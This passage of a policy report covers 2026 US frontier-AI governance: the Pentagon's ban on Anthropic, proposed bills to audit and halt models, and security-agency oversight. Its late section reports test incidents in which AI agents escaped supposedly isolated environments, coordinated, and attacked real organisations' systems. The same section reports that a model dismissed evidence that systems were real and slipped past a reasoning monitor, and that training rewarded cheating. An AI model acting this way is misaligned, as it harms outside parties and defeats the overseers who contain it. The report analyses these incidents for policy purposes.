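All these concerns are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy. They don't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use it to write advertisements. Lin thought measures so broad made sense only as a way to make a public example of Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, also argues that the Pentagon wanted to punish an uncooperative company.

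The majority's best answer is that contractors might put Claude into military systems even after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. Lin pointed out that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000. But those rules exempt standard commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so they could leave a gap that a ban limited to military systems would have filled.

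Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat treats Anthropic as essential and the designation treats it as a danger. The two aren't strictly contradictory, since a government can badly need a supplier that it fears will withhold its product, and compulsion would deal with that fear. But compulsion makes no sense against a supplier that might secretly poison its models, because the government would end up with more of those models. The two threats together are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon mainly wanted different terms, which is enough under the majority's reading of section 4713.

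This reading gives developers a bad incentive. Anthropic stated its limits openly, in a contract the Pentagon had accepted for two years, and lost access to military work for insisting on them. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to have no limits, or to say as little as possible about how training restricts its models. Saying little would leave the military with the same uncertainty that worried Katsas.

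The threat also makes refusal far more expensive. Suppose a developer believes its limits earn it staff and customer loyalty worth $500 million. It would give up a $200 million contract to keep those limits. But if refusing might also lead to a blacklisting that cost it $3 billion, it would give in once the chance of that exceeded 10%. (Only the contract's value comes from the dispute; the other figures are illustrative.) The September ruling showed that a designation can survive in court, which probably raised other developers' estimates of the risk of such a blacklisting.

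### What Anthropic lost and what its rivals did

Anthropic told Lin that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The largest EU fine for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be smaller than that total loss. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the ban meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

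It is less clear how much Anthropic has lost. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave these little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. Still, the growth suggests that a developer with many private customers can survive a designation limited to military work. A smaller company that sold mainly to the government might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close.

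OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the ban. The court record describes the deal's terms only through an internal memo by Amodei, which The Information published. Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in the agreement as "safety theater", but he was an angry competitor who had lost the customer that day. If Hegseth was right that no other supplier had raised these concerns, Anthropic's refusal changed which company's model the military would use more than what the military could do, and so gave the public little protection.

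The ban could still do harm by making other people in the industry afraid to speak. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that it threatened professional debate about how people might misuse the technology, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. But in April the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had not shown that its own speech was chilled during the case, according to MeriTalk. Amodei has kept speaking, and in September he called for an industry slowdown.

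Rival companies are a better place to look for silence. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", but neither company appears among Anthropic's supporters there. Their absence is only weak evidence of fear, because both may have stayed out to win the Pentagon's business or because trade associations were already speaking for the industry. A much better test would be to compare the limits each developer asked for in military contracts before and after February.

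In April, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which had just declared the company's products a danger to its systems. Officials may have judged that using Mythos to find software flaws was less risky than using Claude in combat. But if the government can't do without a developer's best model, it will struggle to convince the developer that a ban will last.

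### Do the two limits bear on catastrophe?

Anthropic's two limits did not cover biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control, and its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations. The ban probably had little direct effect on the chance of such disasters.

Autonomous weapons come closest to posing a catastrophic risk. A single mistaken strike would be terrible but would not meet most definitions of a catastrophe. The danger would be greater if thousands of weapons ran on the same model, because one fault could make them all fail in the same way at once. That supports Anthropic's view that today's models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, although the court record contains no evidence that the Pentagon planned to use Claude on that scale. Surveillance adds to the risk more slowly, by helping a government entrench itself. In a January essay, Amodei warned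 of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

The reasoning in the September ruling could matter more than either limit. If training a model to behave in certain ways "manipulates" it, then training it to refuse help with a deadly virus might also count as manipulation. The Pentagon would have no reason to object to most such safeguards, but military researchers who study biological defence could encounter one, as the public health agency did. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer that discovered after a sale that its model sometimes deceived its operators could warn the Pentagon not to use it in nuclear command, but could not forbid it.

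A company's veto is not a dependable safeguard either. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in the same month that it refused Hegseth's demand, and a later chief executive could drop its two limits on military use as easily. Congress could instead write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that elected officials made the decision and the limits bound the military whichever model it used. Because much of the use would be classified, such a law would also need inspectors with security clearances to check compliance.

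## Proposed legal powers to inspect, license and stop

The June export order and the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic relied on laws that Congress wrote to address other dangers. During 2026, members of Congress, California legislators, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed powers designed for frontier AI. All of the proposals would let outsiders inspect a developer's work, but they differ on who could stop a dangerous model and how certain the danger would have to be.

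### The proposals and where they stand

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which they never formally introduced. It would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Those that failed to comply could face civil penalties and court injunctions. LawAI notes that CAISI would get $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, and would run a scheme of independent verifiers.

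The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) turned the frontier AI provisions of an earlier proposal into a separate bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced it on July 23 and that the House referred it to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, is a policy blueprint without legislative text. Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes its main request. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would make blocking a model much harder than the June framework had suggested, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part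 of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said on December 7 that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills that California legislators introduced on the same day. AB 1 would make developers assess and address severe threats before they use a model internally or release it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, doing research and serving customers. The same office could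 cap the computing power used for frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research.

The four national proposals compare as follows.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to stop a model | The developer broke its duties | Imminent catastrophic risk | None | Imminent catastrophic risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model |
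| Who decides | A court | The Commerce Secretary | The developer | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Proof required | A breach | "Adequate evidence", if the developer asks for a hearing | – | Enough to persuade a court that gives Commerce no deference |
| If officials are slow | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Appeal | Higher courts | A hearing, then a federal court | – | Higher courts |
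| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $10 million a day for defying an order, and prison if wilful | Unspecified | – |
| State law | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides laws on the same risks | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, and also bars states from suspending models |

None of the four proposals would license models, though the FRONTIER Act would license inspectors. Developers could therefore sell a new model unless somebody acted to stop them.

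### Who inspects, and who pays them

The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier with continuing access to its records. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a lot of risk.

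A verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Commerce Department to check each verifier's independence and revoke its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victims can prove wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one claim could bankrupt them, but with this shield their main worry is losing their licence.

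Anthropic's draft bill has no licensing. Shakeel Hashim reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that evaluators could certify themselves under it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warns that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". California's AB 1 would avoid this problem by having the state assign the evaluators, who would work inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

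### A required test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI proposes that once CAISI has enough expertise, the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

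Khan argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. A developer that ignored a warning would risk damage to its reputation and later lawsuits. Khan thinks this is workable for most harms but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. The deadline adds to the problem by weakening the rule most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could finish three evaluations a month and developers submitted five models, two models, possibly the most dangerous, would be released without a completed evaluation.

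OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, an advantage Khan acknowledges. It would also improve on the current voluntary scheme, whose results are secret. A company that released a model against a published warning would struggle to defend that decision to a jury.

Khan proposes giving the agency a time-limited extension if it misses its testing deadline, instead of granting the developer automatic permission. An extension without a limit would let an underfunded agency ban models by not testing them. But a single 30-day extension would cost the example developer with $50 billion in annual revenue $205 million, the same as the voluntary scheme's 30-day wait. It would also give Congress a reason to fund the agency properly.

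### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers development and internal use as well as release, so the Commerce Secretary could act while a model was still inside the company. The procedure has four stages:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
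2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

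Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June shutdown, before any judge looked at the evidence. The hearing is a weak substitute for court review, because the Secretary who issued the order would also judge it.

If the example developer earned a tenth of its revenue from the model, defying the order would bring in about $13.7 million a day, more than the maximum fine of $10 million for each daily violation. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

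The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised orders like the one in June but wouldn't rule them out, because an official could give a different reason. The June order, for example, relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

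### How sure should officials be?

An official can make two mistakes: blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. Let D be the cost of wrongly blocking, H the cost of wrongly allowing, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (D + H)

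If H is a hundred times D, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

The threshold depends heavily on how large the disaster might be. Suppose wrongly blocking a model for 45 days costs $600 million, roughly the revenue the example developer would lose.

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Block if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 37.5% |
| $60 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.06% |

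The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, like California's, starts at $1 billion in damage. It therefore covers all three rows, and no single probability could be right for every case.

The formula also assumes that blocking prevents all of the harm. An order might prevent only a tenth of it if an open-weight model with the same abilities were about to be released. If H is a hundred times D, the threshold would then rise from 1% to about 9%.

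Anthropic's draft appears to require far more certainty. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

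Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a judge took that to mean a better-than-even chance of catastrophe, the law would treat a wrongful block as being as bad as a missed disaster. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the harm from a missed disaster (H) is a hundred times the harm from a wrongful block (D). The expected harm is 10D from allowing the model and only 0.9D from blocking it, but the judge would have to allow it.

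A judge might read the draft differently, because Commerce has to prove that a risk exists, and a 2% chance of mass deaths is a risk. The FRONTIER Act leaves the same question open by defining catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" without setting a minimum probability. Both texts also use the word "imminent", which may be a bigger obstacle. A thief might keep stolen model weights for months before using them, and by the time an attack was imminent, an order to the developer would be useless.

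### Reasons for a high bar

When dangerous models are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag about 50 safe ones and probably the dangerous one. A flagged model would have about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, enough to block it under a rule that blocks any model with at least a 1% chance. But officials would then block more than 50 safe models for every dangerous one, and Congress and the public seem unlikely to tolerate that for long.

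Officials could also abuse the power. A Secretary who could stop any model on a 1% suspicion would rarely need to do it, because developers would be afraid to refuse any request, even one unrelated to safety. Anthropic had particular reason to worry, because a federal judge had found that the government illegally retaliated against it. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it.

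The formula can include the danger of abuse as part of D. If abuse doubled the harm from wrongful blocks, the threshold would rise from about 1% to 2%. Abuse would have to make wrongful blocks a hundred times as harmful to justify requiring a 50% chance of catastrophe. Someone who fears that a president could use control over AI to stay in power might accept that figure, but it is a much stronger claim than that officials sometimes treat companies unfairly.

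Limiting how long an order can last is a better protection against abuse than a very high standard of proof. Mowshowitz argues that officials should take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Cimino had compared Anthropic's approach to the law on urgent workplace dangers, but Mowshowitz notes that that law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the company. A three-day order would cost the example developer about $41 million instead of $600 million, so it could reasonably rest on weaker evidence. Congress could let the Commerce Secretary issue a three-day order immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it. That would be faster than Anthropic's draft and harder to abuse than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

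### Published rules or case-by-case pressure

A developer that knows the rules can build a safeguard before it finishes a model, instead of learning at the last minute that the government wants one. Published rules also apply to its rivals, so they avoid the dangers of pressuring only one developer. Finally, they give judges a standard for reviewing an official's decision, which judges mostly lack when the decision is purely discretionary.

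The government's handling of new models in 2026 shows the uncertainty that results without such legal powers. The White House described its unpublished testing framework to a handful of technology companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Advocacy groups replied that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to tell the public how it reviews models. Smaller developers could also complain that their largest competitors might know the rules when they did not. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that the uncertainty hurts officials too.

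The main objection is that rules fall behind the technology. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Anthropic's draft is especially vulnerable to this objection because, as Hashim points out, Commerce might never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

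The FRONTIER Act handles change better. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year, after public comment. But the Under Secretary could raise, not lower, the computing threshold that defines a frontier model. Because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, a new model as dangerous as today's best could soon fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

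The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary skip the technical assessment of a model. Before making a final finding against a model, the Secretary must apply any relevant test methods that the Secretary has published, but the Secretary could publish none. An easy fix would be to require the department to publish its methods. The decision would stay flexible, but developers and judges could check it against those methods. Officials could still keep individual test questions secret.

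### Overriding state law

Companies want one national standard, and Congress has an obvious reason to set one, since catastrophic risk crosses state borders. Under California's AB 1, a single state office could suspend the training of a model that hospitals and federal agencies across the country depended on. But the states have passed laws while Congress has only debated them, so a federal law overriding the state laws could replace working rules with weaker or later ones.

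The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this provision had already brought Trahan significant pushback. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override was broad enough to make the draft harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override covers only catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it has no end date. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

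The trade might be worthwhile for incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act counts loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights as critical incidents even if nobody is hurt, which would close two gaps in California's law.

The timing is harder to defend, because the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on enactment but give large developers at least a year after that to publish their frameworks. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, there will be a period with neither. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

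The federal proposals would affect California's new bills unevenly. The FRONTIER Act covers outside audits, so it would probably displace AB 1's state-assigned evaluators. The state's power to suspend a model might survive, because the Act's override of state law doesn't mention such orders and its clause on exclusive means binds only federal officials. Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. In June, the company had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. After the criticism in October, Cimino said Anthropic would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

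*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Unless the new version resolves this, a court would have to decide whether another order like the one in June was legal.

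### Lobbying and smaller rivals

Developers and their investors also fund political groups on both sides of the debate to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

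A developer can also influence a bill without spending anything on elections. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources and doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

Critics have long accused large developers of favouring rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a potential "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. A hypothetical $20 million compliance bill would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million.

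The charge is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying the rules to large AI spending protects smaller innovators. A company has to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. If anything, this exempts too much, because a secretive developer with no product to sell could spend $20 billion on training without having to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Such a company might be more dangerous than one with millions of customers, because fewer outsiders would see its models. Removing the revenue test for developers that spend billions would close this gap without burdening small companies.

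Large developers can gain more from shaping the tests than from raising their rivals' costs. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement and to use measurements that the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. CAISI needs the companies' help because most of the experts work for them, but it could publish its methods, have independent researchers check them, and keep the final decision. The larger budget in the June draft would make that easier, because CAISI would depend less on expertise from the companies it tests.

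## The case for oversight by security agencies

The bills before Congress would leave most decisions about frontier models to companies, courts and the Commerce Department. The people whom Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls "security hawks" expect defence and intelligence agencies to take charge instead. The argument for such security oversight has five steps:

1. Some models could help people cause mass harm if someone stole or misused them.
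2. Hostile states will try to steal those models.
3. Companies cannot keep such states out by themselves.
4. Security agencies have intelligence and skills that companies lack.
5. Those agencies should therefore oversee the most dangerous systems.

Leicht accepts much of this but opposes leaving AI to the intelligence agencies. The evidence about theft is fairly strong, but it supports getting help from those agencies more than giving them control.

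### What a thief would gain

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Attackers can also misuse a model without stealing it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent for espionage against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on a service it monitored, but it could not have monitored a stolen copy in this way.

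Protecting a model's weights keeps its abilities from most attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. A state with its own AI developers would gain more from stealing the weights, because its developers could build on the model.

### How hard it is to keep a state out

States have the means to try to steal a frontier model's weights. Leaked documents showed that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and other governments have since invested heavily in such operations. There is much less public evidence that spies have taken a frontier model's weights. By 2024 RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, or arguably two, and neither appears to have involved a foreign state. But intelligence services often go undetected for years, so the lack of public cases is only slightly reassuring.

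RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security software, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Few copies of the weights, all monitored; outside security reviews |
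| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except when serving customers; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

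The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because frontier models are large. If a model takes up two terabytes, a thief with a connection of one gigabyte per second could copy it in 33 minutes. With a device that let out only one megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days, giving security staff much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers could use such limits without harming legitimate work.

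RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, its highest security level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since provided a first attempt at detailed requirements for SL5.

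Companies can improve their security considerably without waiting for the government. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

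Not every company will make that choice, because security slows research and the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. That is a good reason for a binding standard, but a civilian regulator could enforce one too.

Even if a developer's model weights were perfectly protected, a rival with enough computing power could train a similar model using leaked know-how for improving AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines this know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

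### What the agencies would do

Oversight would start with a security standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests precise rules for basic protections and broader goals for stopping state attackers. For example, a rule might specify how staff log in, while the developer could decide how to meet a goal such as preventing a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights.

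Agencies could also help vet staff. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, and a company can't check a job applicant against intelligence files. The government already screens transport workers, and Mitch and colleagues propose offering AI companies similar screening.

Threat intelligence is probably the agencies' most distinctive contribution. If the NSA learns that foreign spies are targeting a brand of network equipment, it could warn every developer that uses it. To share such intelligence safely, officials can remove the details that would reveal a source, or give security clearances to a few company employees. But people Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved.

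Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and check whether a company follows its security plan. Government hackers could then try to break in. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect American networks, already offer defence contractors free testing of this kind. After a real breach, the same experts could help a developer find the intruder and warn other companies.

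### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched four models for AI. The ratings in the last two rows are their judgements.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Supported self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
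| Who must comply | Developers of high-risk models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Companies that choose to join | Nobody |
| Who runs it | A Commerce Department body | The government's civilian purchasing agency | An industry consortium | Each company, with government help |
| Main checks | Inspections and government break-in tests | Outside audits and regular scans | Outside audits and regular scans | None required |
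| Strongest sanction | Fines and a halt to training or release | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate, with publicity | None |
| Security | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low | Low |

Even the strictest of these models puts a civilian body in charge. The NSA could test a developer's defences, but the Commerce Department would write the rules and impose the penalties. High security therefore doesn't depend on giving an intelligence agency final authority.

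The power to halt training would matter more than the fines. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a $10 million fine plus $5 million a day for the worst violations. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $5 million every 53 minutes.

Authorisation for federal use would be quicker to set up because it needs no new law, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. Authorisation could also exclude useful suppliers. Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring SL5 for developers whose models handle secret data. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was unachievable, so that rule might have kept Anthropic out of the top-secret work the Pentagon cleared it to do.

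Industry certification and self-regulation depend heavily on trust, and the record of self-certification is poor. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password to log in. The Pentagon now requires many contractors to undergo an outside assessment. The example is also a warning about security oversight, because the Pentagon had accepted contractors' assurances for years.

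### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The first incident to become public was a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other and that around 700 took part in the attack.

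OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search of internal records at Anthropic, which reported three incidents on July 30. In August, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company. In September, The Indian Express reported a similar failure at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, unnoticed since January, when it came across the missing records in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

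Security inspectors could probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents by checking whether the test environments were really isolated. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, whereas RAND's SL3 calls for two. But the fault was in a partner's system, so the inspectors would have had to look beyond the company's own buildings, and a competent civilian inspector could have made the same check.

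The OpenAI breach would have been harder to prevent, because the agents escaped through a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. An intelligence agency might have known about the flaw but kept it secret for its own use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity and that Hugging Face's team stopped it on its own systems.

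Government experts can also misjudge such risks. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a July test, and the model attacked a real software project during it. That was a different mistake from leaving a connection open by accident, but it shows that putting a state body in charge doesn't guarantee containment.

### Theft protection and misaligned models

Some defences work against both thieves and misbehaving models. A network that blocks outgoing traffic makes it harder for a spy to copy the weights out and for a model to reach another company's systems. Limits on staff accounts also leave fewer passwords for a model to steal.

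But guards and sealed networks don't change what a model tries to do. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded that its models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

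The causes may lie in training, where a security inspector would be unlikely to look. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, contributed to the incidents. In the spring it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Finding such faults requires people who understand how training shapes behaviour, and most of them work for AI companies, universities and independent evaluators.

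Monitoring has a similar difficulty. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors did reliably catch this kind of behaviour in the company's tests. Intelligence agencies have long experience of human deception, and some of it may be useful, but they have no obvious advantage over AI researchers in detecting such behaviour in models.

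### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

The United States protects nuclear technology in two ways. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, oversees the sites that make and maintain weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian power plants, and can shut them down.

Both have prevented the worst outcomes. Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon or sabotaged an American nuclear plant badly enough to release radiation. Both have also had alarming failures. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Investigators found that cameras were broken and that guards had responded poorly to alarms.

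The NRC's worst known lapse concerned safety. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection that required shutting down the reactor. When workers inspected it in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. In mock attacks during the 1990s, NRC teams also found significant security weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested.

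These records don't show that either kind of overseer is better. Mitch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wider group of industries they studied, because there was too little public data on how secure the companies were. The clearest difference is that the NRC publishes its penalties and notices of violations, while much of the information about weapons sites is secret. The public heard about the Y-12 break-in partly because the intruders wanted attention.

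Protecting a model is also more like protecting a bomb's design than protecting uranium. Guards can count uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. The most relevant precedent is therefore the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it under strict secrecy and vetted the staff, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

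### Secrecy, foreign researchers and offensive use

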